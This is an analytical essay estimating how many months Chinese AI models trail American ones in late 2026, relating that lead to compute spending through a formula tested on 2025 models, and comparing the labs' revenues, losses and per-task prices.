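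In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched the level that the leading models had reached in February, so on the short tasks it counted as only four months behind. AISI warned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the April jumps.

A forward-looking gap tells us how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If both sides improve steadily, the two gaps are:

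backward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ leader's points per month

forward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ follower's points per month

The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, which is 5.5 points above Kimi K3, and found that Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. At that speed, Moonshot would reach 161 a little under five months after K3's announcement in mid-July.

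scaling01's more careful calculation has Moonshot reaching 161 on 23 December 2026, and gives the forward-looking gap as 8.6 months. That sounds much longer than five, but it counts from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, instead of from July. If we use the trend for leading Chinese models in general, they reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview or nearly eight after K3. A forward-looking figure is hard to interpret unless we know its starting date and whose progress it assumes.

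The choice between a single lab and a general trend also affects the backward-looking gap. K3's score fell between those of two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. When scaling01 instead fitted lines to all the frontier models from each country, the gap came to 6.1 months. A trend line is less sensitive to when individual models happen to be released, and it shows whether the gap is growing. But if K3 really did break from the earlier trend, the line will exaggerate how far behind it was. The nearest American models are a better guide to how far behind a single model is, but I would use the trend for a country.

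### Models the public can't use

All of these estimates measure the time between releases, but labs finish models before they release them. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally capable. The time between the dates on which the two labs finished them is:

gap between labs = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If the releases are five months apart, and the American lab held its model back for two months and the Chinese lab for one week, the labs are nearly seven months apart.

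American labs usually wait longer to release a finished model. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, much of it for testing. Chinese labs can use that time to keep improving their scores. But Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before releasing it widely, and SpaceX's lab, in Interconnects' view, moves at closer to the Chinese pace.

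We can measure the delay between internal access and public release in one case, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with an ECI of 160 against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. Its staff therefore had a model of roughly this level three and a half months before the public did. That delay is probably longer than usual, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing might typically add about a month to the American lead.

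Including unreleased models affects the forward-looking gap more than the backward-looking one. K3 scored far below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview doesn't change which older models K3 matched. But it raises Anthropic's estimated rate of progress from 18 to 25 ECI points a year and gives Chinese labs a higher score to reach.

The gap between releases matters to a customer choosing a model. The gap between labs is a better measure of what American spending has bought, because an American lab's decision to delay a release for two more months of testing has nothing to do with how many chips it has.

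### The gap in December 2026

None of the estimates in months covers the latest models from both countries. The best recent comparison is the Intelligence Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in late November. The gap was six points in late April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). It narrowed to three in July, then grew to nine in September. Some of the growth comes from the changes to the tests.

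We can roughly convert the gap to months using September's scores. On that version of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 50, so the frontier had passed K3.1 Pro's 47 by 9 June at the latest. That would put K3.1 Pro at least five and a half months behind in late November. This assumes that a score of 47 meant much the same in September and November, which may not be true after the latest change of method.

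This fits the other evidence reasonably well. The stricter reading of ECI for early 2026 gives a gap of six months, as do CAISI's July assessment and scaling01's trend lines. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure is the main evidence that the gap has nearly closed, but it comes from a single test with a ceiling, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Qian is right that ECI shows no sign that China is about to catch up.

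The best single estimate for December 2026 is that the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, counting only public releases, though anything from four to eight months is defensible. If unreleased models are included, the gap is probably seven to nine months, because American labs hold their models back for longer. The gap is close to zero for building web pages and for school mathematics contests, and larger for long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Chinese models may well take more than six months to match the current American ones, since American models improved so much in the autumn, but nobody has yet measured how long it will take them to match Claude Fable 5.2.

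## How far spending predicts lead time

If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind, is that more or less than we should expect from the difference in spending? To answer, we need to convert an advantage in computing power into months of lead time.

### A formula for the lead

The formula below is our own calculation. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and both use equally efficient methods. The follower's effective compute grows for two reasons: methods become a times as efficient each year, and the follower gets c times as much compute each year. It reaches the leader's present level after t years, when:

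(a × c)ᵗ = R

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the lag in years:

t = ln R ÷ (ln a + ln c)

If the leader has ten times the compute, methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's compute triples each year, the lag is:

2.30 ÷ (1.79 + 1.10) = 0.80 years, or 9.6 months

If the follower's compute stops growing, c is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or 15.4 months.

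| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Lag if the follower's compute triples yearly | Lag if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 6.7 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | 9.6 months | 15.4 months |
| 20 | 12.4 months | 20.1 months |
| 100 | 19.1 months | 30.8 months |

The lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. In the middle column, each doubling of that ratio adds 2.9 months, whether the leader goes from twice the follower's compute to four times or from 50 times to 100. But each doubling costs the leader twice as much as the one before. If the follower spends $1 billion a year on computing and the leader spends $10 billion, another 2.9 months of lead would cost the leader another $10 billion a year, and the next 2.9 months would cost a further $20 billion a year.

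Strictly, this is a forward-looking gap, because it depends on how fast the follower's compute grows. For the backward-looking gap, c should be the growth of the leader's compute. The two gaps are the same if both sides' compute triples each year. Tripling is a reasonable guess for the leaders, since OpenAI's computing costs have been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, but we have no such figure for Chinese labs as a group.

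We can also use the formula to estimate the compute ratio from the lead. A gap of six months implies that the leader has 18^0.5, or about 4.2, times the follower's effective compute. The defensible range of four to eight months implies a ratio between 2.6 and 6.9. These ratios are much lower than the fourteen-to-one ratio in chips owned, but close to the five-to-one ratio we got after adding smuggled and rented chips.

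The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both sides have the same methods at the same time. R should be twice as large if the leader has secret methods that are twice as efficient, and a third as large if distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far. We also have to choose which compute to compare, because a lab's final training runs, its research and its parent company's data centres give very different ratios.

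### How quickly methods improve

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind ECI. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell which of the two made them better. The researchers got round this by looking at three families of open-weight models from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe, so the differences within a family should come from compute. They used this equation:

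capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k across the three families was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

Estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to fiftyfold. The LLaMA family implies fivefold, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. With a tenfold advantage and the follower's compute tripling each year, our formula gives a lag of 25 months if there is no improvement and 5.5 months if it is fiftyfold.

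We can use the same paper to check the formula without knowing a. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A tenfold advantage therefore gave a lead of about 0.7 years, or 8.4 months. Using the lowest value of k instead of the average gives six months, and using the highest gives ten. The 8.4-month estimate is close to our 9.6, but we are assuming that compute helps current models as much as it helped Meta's older ones.

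Lead time depends as much on how fast the frontier moves as on the size of the capability gap. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. A follower seven points behind would be 14 months behind at the old rate but only six months behind at the new one. The lag in months can therefore shrink even if the follower gets no closer in capability.

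Better methods let a lab with little compute train a model that used to be out of its reach, but they don't reduce R if the leader adopts them too. As in our example of Big and Small, the follower gains on the leader only until the leader copies its methods.

### Do big labs gain more from new methods?

The formula treats a new method as equally useful to everyone who adopts it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this.

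An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of those gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Published estimates for the ones they didn't test contributed less than another tenfold, so together they explained less than a 100-fold gain, under 1% of the earlier estimate.

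Most algorithmic progress seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design that nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The researchers could then account for a total improvement of 3,360-fold, with 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) coming from methods whose benefits grow with scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

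The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many, so applying the findings to models of that size requires a large extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the same idea, in which better algorithms don't help a developer that lacks the compute to use them. A follower whose compute had stopped growing would stop improving instead of catching up in 15.4 months. This doesn't fit what Chinese labs have done. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for example, matched V4-Pro with less than half the pre-training compute.

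A milder version would make little difference to the gap between American and Chinese labs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If the benefit grows steadily between those points, it rises by a factor of about 1.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would effectively have 13 times as much, which would add about a month to its lead. Gains of this kind seriously disadvantage a university with a few dozen chips, but Kimi K3's training run, at an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is large enough that Moonshot can probably use most of the same methods as Anthropic.

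### A test on models from 2025

Epoch AI has published training compute and ECI scores for several models released in 2025. These models are no longer current, but labs have disclosed so little since then that this data is still the best test of the formula.

To find the actual lead, we convert the difference in ECI to months at 14 points a year, then adjust for the time between the two releases. For instance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.0 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Five points equal 4.2 months at that rate, and Kimi came out three months later, so GPT-5's lead was just over seven months.

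| Larger training run | Smaller training run | Compute ratio | Predicted lead | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | DeepSeek-R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴) | 88 | 19 months | 1 month behind |
| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | 8 | 8 months | 1 month behind |
| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴) | 119 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴) | 16 | 11 months | 7 months |

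The formula overestimates the lead every time. It is most accurate for GPT-5 and Kimi, the leading American and Chinese models of autumn 2025, and very inaccurate for both of xAI's models.

Some of the inputs may be wrong. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", those for Grok 3 and Kimi K2 Thinking "likely", and only the one for DeepSeek-R1 "confident". But only a very large error could explain the formula's wrong predictions. Even if Grok 4 used a tenth as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the formula would predict a ten-month lead over Kimi, when the actual lead was six months.

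The comparison with R1 also puts Grok 3 at a disadvantage, because R1 reasons at length before answering and the version of Grok 3 in the table does not. R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, with overlapping margins of error. xAI's smaller Grok-3 mini, which does reason at length, scored 140.7.

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, is a fairer comparison for Grok 3 because neither reasons at length. In Epoch AI's more recent set of scores, which differ slightly from those above, the original V3 has 133.1, Grok 3 has 139.1 and R1 has 139.7. Grok 3's training run was about a hundred times as large as V3's and produced a gain of six points. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points with far less additional compute by training V3 to reason, which took less than a month and perhaps a fifth more compute than V3 had used.

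Two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in capability. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b 11 days later. Their estimated training compute was almost identical, at 4.8 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI scored Qwen3 at 145.3 and gpt-oss at 139.6, a difference of nearly five months of frontier progress. The April version of Qwen3, listed with the same compute as the July version, scored about the same as gpt-oss.

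### Meta and the other big spenders

Moonshot passed Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4's release. By the summer, Moonshot's models were ahead of those from several American companies with far more chips. The table lists the computing power each lab was using at the end of 2025 and its best ECI score as of mid-August 2026.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Best model | ECI |
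|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| Moonshot | Perhaps 20,000 (reported lease) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a public model that scored higher than Kimi K3. (Google's best score came from a model in its cheaper Flash series, so it probably understates what DeepMind could do.)

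Meta is the clearest case of high spending without a matching lead. It expects to spend $135–145 billion on capex in 2026, while Alibaba spends about $30 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Yet Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, just above Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The margins of error for these two models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overlap, so it is safest to call them level. Meta's lab had about 50 times as many H100-equivalents as Moonshot reportedly leases, and the formula predicts that this would give Meta a 16-month lead. Even if Moonshot had five times as many chips as reported, the predicted lead would be almost ten months.

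Muse Spark 1.2 was roughly as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese models usually are. It scored almost exactly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, then nearly eight months old, and one point below GPT-5.3 Codex, then six months old.

Meta's spending on compute seems to have helped it catch up, though not take the lead. In April 2025 its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0, four points behind DeepSeek-V3's March update. A year later, the first Muse Spark scored 152.6, a gain of nearly 20 points while the frontier was gaining 14 a year. A lab without plenty of chips would have found it hard to recover so quickly.

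Among the American labs, compute predicts model scores moderately well. Two of the three labs with the most compute have the two highest scores. OpenAI had 2.8 times as many H100-equivalents as SpaceXAI, for which the formula predicts a lead of 4.3 months, and the difference in their scores was equivalent to 4.8 months. But Anthropic had the best model with about a third less compute than OpenAI, and the formula doesn't account for the quality of a lab's research.

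### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is the best recent evidence on final training runs. The figure covers both pre-training and post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of the models under that limit advanced the frontier.

xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. Every 2026 Claude model in Epoch AI's September scores is at least 13 points better than Grok 3, and if Kaplan's "most" applies to them too, most took less than a third of its compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5 itself needed about 3 × 10²⁶, so the very best models may still come from very large runs.

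Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability. A developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article. But Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

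Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation. By our earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, so even ten runs of that size would have taken 12% of the total.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, or prediction error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Better pre-training can't explain that improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose final run probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, had a clearly lower loss than o3 on OpenAI's own test data, yet scored lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 compared with 149.

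Pre-training has become important again since then. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI tests its models on a small set of its own code, and thezvi mentions a concern that the change in trend is an artefact of the measurement. 机器之心 reports that METR also found that progress on ECI had not sped up as much.

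OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the faster improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. If that is right, some of the compute that OpenAI used for experiments in 2024 and 2025 did not lead to better models until 2026. Comparing one year's spending with the same year's models would leave out this delay, as well as the time needed to build a data centre.

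Secret methods also complicate the comparison with Kimi K3. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 4.5 times K3's compute, which predicts a lead of 6.3 months. If Anthropic's methods were also twice as efficient as Moonshot's, the predicted lead would be more than nine months. To explain a six-month gap, we would then have to suppose that distillation, or some other advantage of following, had roughly doubled the value of Moonshot's compute. We can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether both advantages exist or neither does.

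### Which spending to compare

We can now put each of the ratios from earlier sections into the formula, using sixfold growth in efficiency and threefold growth in compute.

| What we compare | American ÷ Chinese | Predicted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2026, four US companies and three Chinese | 5–8 | 7–9 months |
| AI chips owned, five US hyperscalers and all Chinese companies | 14 | 11 months |
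| The same, with China's smuggled and rented chips | 5 | 7 months |
| R&D computing in 2025, Anthropic and Z.ai | 11 | 10 months |
| R&D computing in 2025, Anthropic and MiniMax | 22–29 | 13–14 months |
| Final training run, most 2026 Claude models and Kimi K3 | Under 5 | Under 7 months |

Judged against the measured gap of about six months, capex looks like one of the better predictors of lead time, but this is mostly luck. Capex counts a lot of equipment that labs never use and misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These errors partly cancel out when we compare countries, but not when we compare individual companies such as Amazon and Anthropic.

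Final-run compute also gives about the right answer for K3, but its compute figure depends on a guess about its training data. In 2025 the same measure put Grok 4 eight months ahead of GPT-5, but Grok 4 was behind. The measure also leaves out the compute used for experiments.

The predictions from R&D computing are well above six months, which makes them look the worst in the table. We should compare them with Z.ai's and MiniMax's own gaps, because those two companies don't make the best Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, between two American models that were 6.9 and 8.3 months old. MiniMax's M3 scored 147.8 the same month, between two that were 9.8 and 11.7 months old.

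The formula predicts a gap of ten months for Z.ai and 13 or 14 for MiniMax. It ranks the two gaps correctly but overestimates each by about two or three months. Those errors would disappear if each company got about twice as much progress from each unit of research computing as Anthropic does. That is plausible for a follower, which can skip some of the leader's failed experiments and learn from the outputs of the leader's models.

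R&D compute, which includes both experiments and final training runs, is the best of the four predictors. It is the only one that ranks the individual companies correctly, and it matches what Kaplan says about where compute matters. I would rank a lab's total compute second, because it separates OpenAI from SpaceXAI fairly well even though it includes chips that serve customers. Final-run compute comes third and capex last. However, this test covers only two companies, and when we chose the growth rates, we had checked them only against the national gap. DeepSeek and Moonshot might not fit the pattern, but we can't check because they don't publish accounts.

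None of these measures can predict a lead to within a month or two. Qwen3 and gpt-oss used the same training compute but were nearly five months apart, which is most of the current gap between the US and China.

The choice of measure also changes what an extra month of lead seems to cost. By the formula, doubling Anthropic's 2025 research computing would have cost about $4.1 billion a year and added 2.9 months to its lead over Z.ai. Doubling the four biggest spenders' capex would cost about $730 billion a year. It would add the same 2.9 months only if the labs got their usual share of the new chips and the Chinese companies didn't increase their spending in response.

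## Whether each strategy can pay for itself

Whether an extra 2.9 months of lead is worth $4.1 billion a year to Anthropic depends on what customers will pay for a model that is a few months ahead. In the 2025 accounts we compared earlier, all three labs lost money. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent $2.75, MiniMax about $6 and Z.ai about $12.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue, and OpenAI was spending more than $2.

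| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Computing commitments | $895 billion | About $750 billion by 2030 |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion, from its stock market listing | Seeking $20 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, according to Financial Express. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Some investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes count as a larger debt when the shares rise in value. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to whether the business pays for itself.

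OpenAI's quarterly figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Sales had surged after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, then stalled when customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2.

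OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't quite comparable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI that circulated in September came from an attempt to count its revenue the way Anthropic does, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

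Anthropic needs to keep growing to stay near break-even. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months, while its computing costs in the third quarter were running at about $39 billion a year. If the whole $70 billion is an ordinary running cost, revenue has to rise by about 45% to cover the increase. Revenue grew that much in the third quarter alone, and the money from Anthropic's listing would cover the bill for a year even if sales stopped growing.

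OpenAI has less room to fund its spending. Its planned computing bill of $12.5 billion a quarter is more than its third-quarter revenue. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover about three years of losses at the third-quarter rate if it is all cash. But the $750 billion of commitments averages more than $180 billion a year.

### What the hyperscalers get back

Hyperscalers make money on AI chips if customers rent them for long enough. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that a chip pays for itself in a little under three years and that Amazon replaces it after five, according to the Finnish asset manager Evli. The data center building lasts 25 to 30 years.

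A company can run short of cash even if every chip it buys is profitable. Suppose it spends $100 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $400 billion in the third, and each purchase returns a third of its cost every year for the next five years. In the third year it spends $400 billion and receives only $100 billion. If it then holds spending at $400 billion, income overtakes spending three years later. Weak cash flow during a boom therefore doesn't show that the investment is bad, but someone has to finance the difference, as lenders did for Anthropic's new sites and partners did for Meta's.

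AI revenue would have to cover about $76 billion a year in depreciation from the 2026 spending, plus electricity and staff. This assumes that four fifths of the four biggest spenders' $730 billion goes on AI, with the cost spread over six years for equipment and 20 for the rest. An estimate cited by You and Bye had the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year in August. A market that size could support one such year of building, but each further year adds its own depreciation, and the labs have to pay for research out of the same revenue.

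The hyperscalers also depend on very few customers. Evli reports a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provides more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, possibly around 70%.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much less confident in the autumn. On 8 October, two large chip-share funds fell 2–3% after news that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, not $70 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December and ended slightly below its 5 November level.

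Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, blamed the whole sell-off on fears that AI was earning less than investors had hoped and that companies would cut their investment, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also mentions worries about financing and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Neither explanation includes Chinese models, though cheap competition could be one reason for disappointing revenue.

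OpenAI cut its planned fundraising from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors were still willing to pay for Anthropic, which had the best public model. Its shares dipped below their listing price at one point but stood 45% above it in early December.

### What Chinese companies earn

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, Epoch AI reported in October. 张 (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the breakdown:

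| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| All six | $11 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models. They leave out most of what AI adds to advertising, shopping and other cloud services, so the 10% understates the value of AI to those two companies.

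The Chinese strategy costs less, but its spending does not appear to be smaller relative to AI revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will spend $97–137 billion on capex this year, which is 9 to 12 times the six companies' AI revenue. The four American hyperscalers' capex is about seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both ratios are crude, because much of the equipment is used for other work.

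The independent labs have been losing a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million in 2025, and that MiniMax made an adjusted net loss of $250 million that year. Z.ai's sales then grew about twentyfold between January and August 2026, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). But in the first half of 2026 Z.ai kept only 24.6% of what developers paid for access to its models after covering the direct cost of providing it. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's margin before training costs at 60–65%.

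Chatbots bring in even less. MiniMax's apps had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 6% paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, so a low paying share isn't unique to China. But ByteDance's Doubao has been free from the start, and AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* points out that Chinese companies are less used to paying for software.

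Price cuts make this worse. DeepSeek cut its price for V4 Pro from $3.48 per million output tokens in May to $0.87 by July. The Business Times reports that more than 1,100 language models compete in China, and that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030.

DeepSeek is an exception. Epoch AI estimates that it keeps 70–80% of what it charges for V4 access, partly because it runs its models efficiently. So subsidies can't fully explain its low prices.

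### Price per token and price per task

Headlines usually compare prices per token. In July the price of a million output tokens was $50 for Claude Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Fortune (2026). By that measure V4 Pro was 57 times cheaper than Fable. Customers, though, want a finished task, and models use different numbers of tokens to finish one:

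cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

A model that costs a tenth as much per token as a competitor costs a fifth as much per task if it uses twice as many tokens.

Input matters too. Sellers charge one price for text that a model reads for the first time, a much lower one for text it has already processed and stored, and usually a higher one for the text it writes. CAISI used these prices per million tokens when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability:

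| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading 100,000 tokens of new documents and writing a 5,000-token summary would cost 19 cents with V4 and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent task that involves reading 20,000 new tokens, rereading a million stored ones and writing 20,000 would cost 12 cents with V4 and 18 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If V4 had to write twice as much to complete the agent task, it would cost 19 cents, slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini.

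CAISI's measurements varied in the same way. On seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the American model, and it was cheaper on five of them. DeepSeek's price cut has since made V4 far more competitive. But the comparison shows that much of the usual price gap disappears when the American model is a cheap one of equal ability instead of the best available.

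Chinese models are clearly cheaper per task than the best American ones as well. Expansión reports that Rhodium cites figures from Artificial Analysis in September of $0.04–0.50 per task for Chinese models, $1–2 for the top GPT models and $2–4 for Claude. An earlier comparison suggests that using more tokens offsets part of the Chinese models' price advantage. In May, a full set of tests cost $4,811 on Claude and $1,071 on DeepSeek, according to PixelMind AI's summary of a CNBC report. If the models were Claude Opus, at $25 per million output tokens, and V4 Pro, at $3.48, then DeepSeek was about seven times cheaper per token but only four and a half times cheaper for the whole set, because it would have used about 60% more tokens.

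Failed attempts cost money too, and when people have to check the work, the price of the model can be the smallest part of the total cost. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $3 and succeeds four times out of five. If an engineer has to check each attempt at a cost of $20, each success costs about $41 with the cheap model and $29 with the expensive one.

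### High usage, low revenue

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies, publishes usage figures for each model. In the week of 5–11 October, Chinese models had about 48% of usage, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3%, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives a much more lopsided result for the same week, with 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. But the total was 172 trillion, and many of the remaining 66 trillion tokens probably belong to American models lower in the ranking.

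OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. That is nearly as many as OpenRouter handled for all models in a week. OpenRouter's figures also exclude big companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even on OpenRouter, Anthropic received over half of the spending in September with 14.8% of the tokens, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Its customers therefore paid, on average, at least 5.8 times as much per token as everyone else's. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the October week, but at its input price of 15 cents per million, they would bring in about $6 million, or $320 million over a year.

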